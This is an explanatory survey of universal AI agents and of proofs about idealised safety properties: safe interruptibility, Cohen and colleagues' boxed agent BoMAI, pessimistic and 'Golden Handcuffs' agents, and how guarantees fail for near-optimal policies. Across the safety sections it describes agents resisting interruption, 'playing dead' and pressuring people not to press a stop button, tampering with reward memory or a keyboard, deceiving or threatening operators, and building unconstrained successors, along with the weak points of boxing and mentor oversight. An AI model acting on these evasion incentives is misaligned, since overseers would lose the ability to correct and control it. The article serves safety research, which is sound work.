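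The evidence against U-Tree is weaker because Veness and colleagues found no public implementation, so they wrote and tuned their own, which was too slow for long runs. They also chose MC-AIXI-CTW's context depth, horizon and exploration rate separately for each problem, so the results don't show how one agent with fixed settings would do on all of them.

The last two columns of the table are nearly equal on six of the eight problems, so most of the success comes from the learned model, not the search. The tree search turned a loss into a gain only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. Veness and colleagues attribute the search's small contribution to their modest choice of problems.

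The ninth problem, a version of the arcade game Pacman, is much larger. The maze has 17 × 17 cells and about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent observes only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and hints about where food is. Nobody knows the optimal score. The agent's score rose with both experience and the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so would raise its score. Its behaviour sometimes became erratic in long empty corridors.

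Veness and colleagues named two main limitations, the first of which is the class of models. The agent will do badly where no tree of limited depth predicts well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience where only a very large tree predicts well. They considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

The second is exploration. A search that looks only a few steps ahead misses most of the later benefits of information, so the agent also takes random actions, at a rate that declines over time. In Pacman the rate was still about 37 per cent after 100,000 steps. These random actions are a third departure from AIXI, in addition to the two replacements.

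### Asking questions about the past

Recent bits summarize many situations poorly. Veness and colleagues already suggested replacing them with answers to yes-or-no questions about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). Its questions are formulas of higher-order logic, such as whether the share of positive tests in some group exceeds a threshold. The recursion for the mixture stays the same, but each branch of a tree now depends on an answer instead of a bit. A question may cover the whole past, so the agent is no longer limited to the last few steps. An agent with a suitable question about the number of steps since the last flash could predict the light in the earlier example.

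The difficulty is then finding the right questions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 questions for their main experiment and had to reduce them to a manageable set. Their method draws small random groups of questions and checks, for each possible reward, which answers help separate situations where that reward is likely from the others. It keeps the questions that are necessary in most of the groups that contain them.

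The experiment simulates an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. At each step the agent sees test results for some people and may vaccinate or quarantine part of the population, starting with those who connect the most others. Positive tests and interventions reduce its reward, and ending the epidemic earns a bonus. Φ-AIXI-CTW improved with experience, while U-Tree and PARSS, two methods based on splitting that had the same questions available, did not. When vaccines were weak, Φ-AIXI-CTW learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly, but it mostly vaccinated when they were strong.

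The agent also kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity, which lowered its reward and had no benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell from the available questions who had already had enough doses. They conclude that its behaviour was not optimal, except perhaps in one experiment with weak vaccines. Its success also depended on how the questions were chosen. When they were selected with random forests, a standard method, the agent's rewards did not improve and even fell. The theorem for this agent has the same form as the earlier bound, applied to predictions of reward, so it helps only if a good model can be expressed in terms of the questions.

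### Adding models while the agent runs

An agent whose initial class contains no good model will not gain one from more data. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a human operator add models during the run. Its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, keeps a limited pool of models, each a mixture of trees over some set of questions. The agent weights the models by how well they have predicted the rewards. When the pool is full, a new model replaces an old one.

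A new model has no prediction record, so it needs a fair starting weight. DynamicHedgeAIXI treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. Suppose the agent's predictions gave the past rewards a probability of 2^(−98), and the best model in the pool gave them 2^(−96). The new model then starts with a quarter of the best model's weight and can overtake it by predicting slightly more than two bits better. If it instead started with the discarded model's weight, say 2^(−140), it would have to predict more than 44 bits better to overtake the best model.

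Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's value estimates approach those of the best sequence of models in the pool. The total squared error grows with the number of switches in that sequence times the logarithm of the number of models, so the average error stays small if the sequence rarely switches models. However, the proof averages over histories that this same sequence generates, so it covers only environments that behave like one of the pool's available models at any given time.

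The agent also differs from AIXI in how it plans. It uses each model to estimate the value of an action, assuming it will afterwards follow the policy suited to that model, and then averages the estimates. Suppose one model predicts a prize behind the left door and another predicts it behind the right. Each estimate is calculated as if the agent will go to the correct door, so looking first seems to bring no benefit. AIXI has to find one plan for all its hypotheses together, so it would count the value of what it could learn by looking.

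In the experiments, a program took the place of the human expert. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one. The share of useful questions in the new models started at 5 per cent and rose 5 percentage points at a time. DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS on the epidemic and on a small taxi problem, and it adapted faster than a variant in which new models inherit old weights. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, U-Tree found them quickly and was more stable, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached the optimum. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning to the human expert". The results show that the agent can use good models when someone supplies them, but the experiments did not test how often a real expert could do so.

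### Predicting returns instead of percepts

*A Model-Free Universal AI* defines an agent, AIQI, that predicts its own return (the discounted reward over the next H steps) for each possible action. The agents described so far instead learn to predict percepts and then search for a plan. Like the same paper's version of Self-AIXI, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, apart from some random actions. Each decision needs one prediction per action instead of thousands of simulations.

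The agent learns each return only H steps later. With H = 3, the return from step 10 includes the rewards of steps 10, 11 and 12. At step 13, AIQI can therefore use the returns from steps 10, 7, 4 and 1, each inserted at its place in the history, to predict the next entry in this series. At step 14 it uses a second series, with the returns from steps 11, 8, 5 and 2, and at step 15 a third.

The paper proves that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimal value, given suitable settings. The proof requires AIQI's predictors to include the true distribution of returns under its own behaviour. This behaviour depends on the predictors, so the condition is circular and hard to satisfy. The paper satisfies it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The paper also reports experiments with a computable approximation of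 AIQI, but the proof does not automatically cover that version because no ordinary program has such an oracle.

Other recent work applies the same fast averaging over trees to a different task. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) uses a method related to context-tree weighting to choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change without warning. Its exploration rule includes Thompson sampling as a special case. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

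## Which safety properties have been proved for idealised agents?

The theorems about MC-AIXI-CTW and its relatives concern prediction and reward, not whether an agent lets people switch it off or avoids a disaster it has never experienced. Four papers from 2016 to 2026 prove results about such safety properties. Each changes the agent or its surroundings, because plain reward maximisation creates the wrong incentives. An agent loses reward when someone switches it off, and can gain reward by taking control of whatever measures its success.

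### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong ask whether an agent will learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside, which is more useful and earns more reward. When it rains, a human stops the robot outside and brings it back in. The robot earns less reward on those trips, so the interruptions may unintentionally teach it to stay inside even when it is dry.

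Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Let π be the agent's own policy and π^INT the one that the operator imposes, such as returning to the warehouse. After a history h, the operator has a tendency I(h), between 0 and 1, to interrupt, and a factor θₜ scales this tendency. The agent then behaves according to

$$\pi^{\theta}(a\,|\,h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\,|\,h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\,|\,h).$$

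The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy becomes optimal even though interruptions shape its experience:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0,$$

where hₜ is a history with interruptions and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy if they stopped at that point. The factor θₜ may approach 1, but only slowly, because an agent that the operator always stopped at the door would never learn what is outside.

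Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods for environments with finitely many states, differ on this test. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and after each step they move it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. For that value, Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any action in s′. Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action taken next, even if the operator chose it.

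Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting, 1 for carrying in a box, and 0 for an interrupted trip. The operator interrupts half of the trips, and we ignore discounting. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best action there earns 1, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages the rewards from completed and interrupted trips, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the operator's.

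The result for Q-learning builds on its usual convergence proof, which doesn't require the agent to choose its own actions but does require that it can reach any state from any other and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and the operator refrains from interrupting with probability 1/√n. An uninterrupted exploratory step then has probability 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so exploration never ends, although the first million visits include only about 14 such steps.

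For general environments, Orseau and Armstrong start from an incomputable agent by Lattimore and Hutter that plans like AIXI but explores more. Averaged over time, this agent becomes optimal in every deterministic computable environment, and Orseau and Armstrong show that it can be made safely interruptible in the same averaged sense. Exploration is harder here because an informative experiment may take many steps in a row. If the operator interrupts each step with probability 0.9, a ten-step experiment finishes on average once in ten billion attempts. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the interruption rate could rise faster than their proofs allow, and how to treat scheduled interruptions, which the agent ought to prepare for.

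The guarantee concerns what the agent learns to do when nobody interrupts it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) discusses a weakness of a related idea, in which an agent plans as if its stop button did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button, but it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It might then "play dead" whenever someone presses the button. Because playing dead loses reward, the agent might also try to persuade people not to press the button, or seek power over them.

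### An agent in a sealed room

Another approach is to ensure that power over the outside world gives the agent no extra reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this with an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator types a short reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to open the door early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining steps all get a reward of 0.

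At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable environment, ν̂, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward in ν̂ over that episode alone. Sometimes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions of an episode instead. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, capped at 1.

Cohen and colleagues assume that BoMAI's prior gives positive weight to the true environment μ and to the mentor's true policy, and that it has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. AIXI's weights of 2^(−K) have infinite entropy, so BoMAI needs a different prior. Under these assumptions, they prove that BoMAI's probability of handing over to the mentor goes to zero, and that its expected reward per episode eventually falls short of the mentor's by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

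BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the episode's rewards are final. So influence over the outside world cannot raise the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

This is true of the real situation, but BoMAI acts on a learned model. In one model, the reward is the number that the operator enters. In a rival model, it is the number later stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both models predict every reward correctly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the rival model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself make an agent behave well.

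### The assumption about memory

BoMAI's prior penalises memory use. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes. During an episode the machine can use only a tape with ℓ cells, and between episodes it can also use an unlimited one. The prior weight is proportional to λ^ℓ for some λ between 0 and 1. A model can save memory by not simulating the outside world during an episode and working out afterwards what happened there. The rival model has to track outside events while producing the episode's rewards, so it should need more cells.

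Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode match some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every model that is accurate enough about the agent's own future, but not benign, uses more cells than μ does. Given this assumption, they prove that

$$\lim_{\lambda\to 0}\;P\big[\text{from some episode on, every }\hat\nu\text{ is benign}\big]=1 .$$

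The proof combines three facts. First, by an earlier theorem of Hutter's, the most probable model eventually becomes accurate along the agent's own path. Second, with high probability it eventually uses no more cells than μ. To show this, Cohen and colleagues merge all models with more cells than μ into one combined model. The probability that this combined model predicts the data at least c times as well as μ infinitely often is at most 1/c. So if λ is small enough that μ starts with more than c times the combined model's weight, the probability that the combined model outweighs μ infinitely often is also at most 1/c. Third, by the assumption, an accurate model with no more cells than μ must be benign.

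This argument requires a severe penalty on memory use. Suppose that the prior weight of each machine is a share v multiplied by λ^ℓ. The machines with more cells than μ then together have at most about λ/v times the weight of μ, where v is μ's share, so a failure probability of 1/1,000 requires λ to be below about v/1,000. If the machine for μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, one extra memory cell must reduce a model's weight as much as about 1,010 extra bits of program would.

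The theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, for which Cohen and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence. They took ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, and looked up the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. A task with a 2-dimensional state needed a layer 20 units wide, tasks with 8 dimensions needed 64 and 128, and tasks with 24 dimensions needed 400 and 1,600. Larger environments tended to need more memory. But most of these networks choose actions or estimate values, whereas the assumption is about models that predict percepts, and the ten tasks are not extensions of one another. Cohen and colleagues present the data mainly to show that the assumption can be tested, and suggest comparing environments where one contains the other.

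They also describe how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. If a pressure sensor detects a leak, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They estimate that a nation or a large company could easily afford this.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that an agent rewarded by its operator has an incentive to be convincing, but needs to be correct only if the operator can tell the difference. They reply that this kind of deception is not an existential danger, so people can experiment until they find a remedy. For instance, the operators could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Another objection is that BoMAI might threaten the operator with some disaster outside the room. They answer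 that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the time before the models become benign. The paper gives only an informal argument for that period, which is that BoMAI should learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it.

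Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and did not run it. They hope others can add its safety features to tractable agents once those exist. If BoMAI's hypotheses include all Turing machines, it is also incomputable as defined, because no program can determine which of those machines will produce another percept.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

BoMAI's safety comes from its room and its short horizon. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace these restrictions with an unrestricted environment and ordinary discounting. They want their agent to avoid disasters that its designers can't describe in advance.

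The agent ranks environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. Call this set M^β. The agent then follows the policy that does best in the worst of these environments:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

With β = 0.95, the agent ignores the least credible environments, to which it assigns a probability of at most 5 per cent in total, and considers all the others, however bad they are.

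Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one environment and one hypothesis about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is 0, because it then sees no action that is safe in every environment of the set.

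The safety theorem is about events. An event E is any set of histories, each ending in an action, such as all those in which the agent has just released a toxin. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses are all the environments that some program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, that μ is one of them, and that a program could check for E within slightly tighter limits. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true rewards always exceed some positive minimum. Then

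$$P\big[\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here μ_E is an environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its prior weight is w(μ_E), which Cohen and Hutter write as a constant c_E times w(μ). The mentor may still cause E, but if the mentor would never cause it, E probably never happens.

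The proof works because the agent can never refute μ_E without causing E. Until then, μ and μ_E predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The weight of μ may fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β, M^β must include μ_E, because the environments left out of M^β have a total weight below 1 − β. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value and hands over to the mentor if there is none.

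If μ_E takes 1,000 bits to describe, a failure probability of 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be about 10^(−303). Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much larger weight on μ. This helps with the complexity of the world but not with that of the event. If adding E to the description of μ takes 50 bits, μ_E always has about 2^(−50) times the weight of μ. Even an agent with half of its belief on μ then needs 1 − β to be about 4 × 10^(−18) for the same failure probability. Environments that have agreed with μ so far also keep their weight relative to μ, which limits how large the weight of μ can become.

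### Matching the mentor without copying it

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of their pessimistic agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. This responds to the obvious objection that such a pessimistic agent will do nothing useful. They mention an experiment by Chris Gaskett (2003) in which maximising the worst case did more harm than good. If asking the mentor kept looking better than acting alone, their agent would keep asking, learn what the mentor's policy leads to, and use that knowledge in its own worst-case planning. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either limit and explain that bounds on total lost reward are impossible in environments with traps.

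An agent that imitated the mentor would also reach the mentor's level, but Cohen and Hutter argue that their agent can do better. In their small example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2, for an average of 3/4. They prove that for every β the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. For realistic tasks, they argue only informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should act on any regularity that its observations make at least 99 per cent certain, and they believe that humans often overlook such regularities.

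The coin example also shows that the safety theorem covers only the last action before an event. Let E be the moment when an observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor flipped the coin at every step, E would have only a small probability. Cohen and Hutter show that with the pessimistic agent, E is certain to happen. Yet for β close to 1, it is almost certainly the mentor, not the agent, who completes E, with one ordinary flip at the end of a run that the agent has already biased. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might therefore complete one that the agent has set up.

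Cohen and Hutter also consider whether the agent would seize control of its reward. The agent may find it plausible that its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard, and also plausible that its reward is how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might test the keyboard hypothesis by taking over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would value that plan at no more than it is worth under the satisfaction hypothesis, where taking over the keyboard annoys the operators. Cohen and Hutter describe this argument as informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

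Whether the agent is computable depends on its class of hypotheses. If the class contains all lower semicomputable environments, the agent's weights and values are no easier to compute than AIXI's. If every hypothesis has computable probabilities, an algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix finds the set M^β and plans to within ε of the best worst-case value. The algorithm searches futures exhaustively, as AIXI does, and Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only for very simple classes. They report no experiments, and hope that practical approximations will preserve the results.

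### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar guarantee with a simpler agent. It plans as AIXI does, without considering the worst case over a set of environments, but its prior allows a wider range of rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the hypotheses in the prior may also give rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. An agent that has always received good rewards therefore has much more to lose than to gain from a new situation.

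The agent follows the policy that maximises expected reward under the universal mixture ξ, with two exceptions:

- If the best expected value V*_ξ is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the safety trigger.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn what the mentors would achieve.

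The agent may have several mentors, human or artificial. Their random takeovers become rarer, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, these takeovers still account for about 70 per cent of the steps around step one million, 26 per cent around step one billion, and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen state their safety theorem using a measure of how novel a moment is, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced in 2017. The measure is based on programs that read the history bit by bit and can halt at any point. A program that halts the first time a reactor exceeds a certain temperature may be short, but a program that halts at an uneventful moment late in the history usually has to contain something like the number of that moment, which makes it longer. The stopping probability M_stop(h) is the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that halt exactly at the end of the history h,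 so it is high for moments that a short program can single out.

The theorem is that, for some constant C,

$$M_{\mathrm{stop}}(h)\ge\frac{C}{L+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{*}_{\xi}(h)\le -1,$$

so a mentor takes over whenever the present moment is novel enough. When the reward-maximising policy does act, it never chooses an action that would make the history that novel. It follows that, with another constant C, if

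$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event E, then the reward-maximising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so.

Each environment that fits the history has a darker variant, which runs one of these programs q alongside and gives a reward of −L forever once q halts. If q halts exactly now, the variant fits the history just as well. It takes |q| extra bits to describe, plus a fixed number c. All these variants together therefore hold at least 2^(−c)·M_stop(h) of the agent's belief, and

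$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;1-(L+1)\,2^{-c}\,M_{\mathrm{stop}}(h).$$

If q and the fixed part together take 30 bits, an L of about 2.1 billion is enough to lower the value to −1. The same calculation applies to a history with one more action added. When the reward-maximising policy acts, the best action has a value above −1, so that action can't complete E.

This guarantee holds with certainty, while the one for the pessimistic agent holds with high probability. It also doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is, since the proof uses only the prior. A larger L extends the protection to repeated events, but blocking the first hundred occurrences of E instead of only the first requires an L about 4,400 times as large.

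### What the handcuffs cost

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, take the amount by which the agent's true value falls short of the mentor's, or 0 if it does not. The theorem assumes that the mixture includes the true environment, with weight w(μ), and that the true rewards are never negative. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps is then at most

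$$\frac{4(L+2)^2}{p^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\;T^{2/3}$$

plus further terms that grow no faster than T^(2/3)·ln T. Here p is the smallest probability with which the agent picks any of the mentors in the comparison. Because the sum grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall goes to zero.

To show that the safety trigger fires rarely, the proof relies on the agent's confidence that the next few rewards will be good. This is enough because discounting makes distant rewards matter little. Such confidence usually grows much sooner than confidence that all future rewards will be good, which under the universal prior may grow more slowly than any computable function, even after a long run of good rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen find that the expected number of steps on which the trigger fires is at most L/(1 − γ)·ln(1/w(μ)). With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a true environment of 1,000 bits, this is about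 69 million steps.

Safety requires a large L, but the capability bound grows with the square of L. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With L = 1,000, a single mentor and the same environment, the bound falls below T only after about 2 × 10²⁸ steps. Each additional bit in the description of the event doubles the necessary L and multiplies this number of steps by 64. The agent may do far better than the bound, but nobody has measured its performance. Ebtekar and Cohen write that experiments will have to show whether some setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

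Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If E is an achievement beyond all of its mentors, and a short program can recognise it, the agent will not be the first to reach it either. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that these are safe. The guarantee also assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, even though each mentor has to continue from whatever situation the other policies have left. The coin example raises the same problem for the pessimistic agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that it needs further study.

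The agent is not computable. As with recursive AIXI, its value function is limit computable and its exact policy is at Δ⁰₃ or lower. Checking whether the value is at most −1 can add a level to the policy, as breaking ties can. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the restriction to quickly decidable events in Cohen and Hutter's paper would make the agent computable in principle but still very slow. They think training neural networks to be pessimistic is more promising, if such networks do approximate Solomonoff's method, as some recent work suggests. Suwandi has since calculated how accurate an approximate predictor must be for a finite-horizon version of the override to make the same decisions.

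Even the exact agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might have no way to stop the successor.

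## Is an agent that is nearly as good also nearly as safe?

The safety theorems just described concern agents that plan exactly. Suppose instead that we know only that a policy π is ε-optimal for the universal mixture ξ. Whether a safety claim about the ideal agent also holds for π depends on the logical form of the claim.

| Claim about the ideal agent | Does it hold for every ε-optimal policy? |
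|---|---|
| Its expected reward is at least v | Yes, with v − ε in place of v |
| It takes a particular action after a particular history | Only if every other action is worse by at least ε |
| It never causes a particular event | Not in general |
| Its value or its actions converge | Not for a fixed ε; if ε shrinks to zero, the value gap closes, but the actions may still never settle |
| Something is true of it in the real environment | Not in general, because ε limits only an average over environments |

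The first row follows from the definition, but it covers only reward. If injuries don't affect the reward, two policies with the same expected reward can differ greatly in how many people they injure.

For the second row, suppose action α is better than every alternative by at least ε. A policy that takes another action falls short by at least ε even if it acts perfectly afterwards, so an ε-optimal policy must take α. If α leads by less than ε, the policy may take a different action. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single step accounts for 1 per cent of the remaining weight, so a tolerance slightly above 0.01 permits an action that loses a whole step's reward.

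### A catastrophe that costs almost nothing

Claims that something never happens are the most fragile. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent knows its environment, so its mixture contains only that environment. The reward is 1 per step until a catastrophe and 0 from then on. A careful action has no risk of causing the catastrophe, while a careless action causes it with probability p = 0.0001 and has no advantage. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

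Always being careful has a value of 1. Let V be the value of always being careless. With probability 1 − p, the agent gets through the step, earns 1, and faces the same situation again, so

$$V=(1-p)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma V),\qquad 1-V=\frac{p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}=\frac{0.0001}{0.010099}\approx 0.0099 .$$

After the catastrophe every policy earns 0, so the careless policy then does as well as the best one. It is therefore 0.01-optimal after every history. But its probability of surviving 100,000 steps is 0.9999 to the power 100,000, about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. The exactly optimal policy never takes the careless action and survives forever.

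The two policies have similar values because of discounting. At any moment, 99 per cent of the value depends on the next 459 steps, and the careless policy has a more than 95 per cent chance of surviving them. If it survives, it takes the same risk over the following 459 steps, and so on for as long as it runs.

A smaller ε only delays the catastrophe. The highest constant risk per step that an ε-optimal policy can take is about ε(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 1 in 100,000, so the catastrophe comes after 100,000 steps on average, compared with 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The limit is also lower for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.9999 and ε = 0.01, it is 1 in a million. But for any fixed ε above 0 and any fixed γ below 1, some ε-optimal policy is certain to cause the catastrophe eventually.

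### Tolerances with a finite sum

The tolerance can shrink fast enough to prevent this. Let ε(t) be the tolerance at step t, and let q be the probability that the agent's action at that step causes the catastrophe. Even with perfect behaviour afterwards, the policy's value is at most 1 − q, so q must be less than ε(t). The probability that the catastrophe ever happens is at most the sum of these risks:

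$$P(\text{catastrophe})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon(t).$$

For example, if ε(t) is 0.01·2^(−t), the sum is 0.01, and the agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe forever.

A tolerance that shrinks to zero does not guarantee safety. Leike and Hutter allow any computable rate, including ε(t) = 1/t, which lets a policy take a risk of 0.01/t at every step. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually. This may take a long time, since the policy has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million steps and a 50 per cent chance of surviving about 10³⁰ steps.

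In a known computable environment that never ends, a program can keep to a schedule of tolerances whose sum is finite. At each step, it plans far enough ahead that the rewards it ignores account for less than half of the tolerance, and it calculates the rest precisely. How far ahead it must plan depends on the schedule. At step 1,000, it must plan about 69,000 steps ahead if the tolerance is 2^(−t), but only about 1,900 if the tolerance is 0.01/t², which sums to about 0.016 over all steps.

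For AIXI, the repair has several limits. First, the catastrophe must lower the reward. If it lowered the reward from 1 to 0.9 instead of to 0, a risk of q would reduce the value by only q/10, and the bound on the probability would be ten times as high. If it did not lower the reward at all, even exact optimality would give no protection. In general, each unit of risk must reduce the value by at least some fixed amount c, and the bound is then the sum of the tolerances divided by c. Second, hardly any action is free of risk under the universal mixture, because some program predicts a disaster after almost every action. The bound then limits only the risk that the policy adds to that of the best action.

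The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs address the problem that a designer who can't describe a disaster in advance also can't assign it a penalty.

The schedule also describes only the policy that a limit procedure eventually settles on. There is no rule for telling when the procedure has settled, so the machine may exceed the tolerance at any step without anyone knowing.

### Risk in the true environment

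The bound above uses the probability that the mixture ξ assigns to the catastrophe. An inequality on which Suwandi bases many of his results relates this to the probability under the true environment μ. Since ξ includes μ with weight w(μ), the probability of an event under ξ is at least w(μ) times its probability under μ, for any given policy. The true risk is therefore at most the bound divided by w(μ).

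For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the tolerances would have to add up to less than about 10^(−303) to guarantee a true risk of at most 1 per cent. After a long history, one can start the sum at the present step and use the current weight of μ, which may be much larger than its initial weight. If that weight is one half, the true risk is at most twice the risk under ξ.

If an accident can happen more than once and its expected number of occurrences under ξ is finite, the same inequality implies that the expected number under μ is finite too, so with probability one the accidents eventually stop. This holds for any positive w(μ), but the bound on the expected number may be as large as 10³⁰⁰.

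Losses of value don't transfer from the mixture to each environment in this way, because a policy can lose reward in one environment and gain it in another. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments. In the first, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. Both actions are worth 1/2 under the mixture. An exact planner that breaks ties in favour of action 0 takes action 0, but an approximate planner that overestimates action 1 by any amount takes action 1. The approximate planner loses nothing under the mixture but loses all the reward in the first environment. If we call a reward of 0 a failure, the probability of failure there rises from 0 to 1. The approximate planner is no less safe on average, since it succeeds in the second environment, where the exact planner fails. But a claim of safety in the first environment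 would be true only of the exact planner.

As the agent learns, its expectations about its own reward become accurate, but a catastrophe may come first.

### Interruptions and the sealed room

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* defines safe interruptibility as a limit in the true environment μ. An approximate policy is also safely interruptible if its shortfall under μ goes to zero on the histories it generates. Being close to optimal under ξ doesn't ensure this, and neither does keeping the shortfall within a fixed tolerance.

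An example from Orseau and Armstrong shows what a fixed tolerance permits. In one state, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to a second state, where it can earn 1 again but an operator may interrupt it. The discount factor is 1/2. Without interruptions, the best policy has a value of 1 and staying forever has a value of 0.9. They show that an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will stay in the first state forever if at least half of the interruptions take effect. A policy that ignores interruptions but has a tolerance of 0.11 may also stay there forever. With a tolerance of 0.05 or less, it cannot stay even once, because each decision to stay lowers the value by at least 0.05.

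Their result for Q-learning doesn't depend on any approximation of this kind, because Q-learning is already a program.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes benign (BoMAI is the agent in the sealed room). Their proof covers the histories that any policy generates, so the result holds even if the planner is inexact or very bad. The agent must still identify the most probable model exactly.

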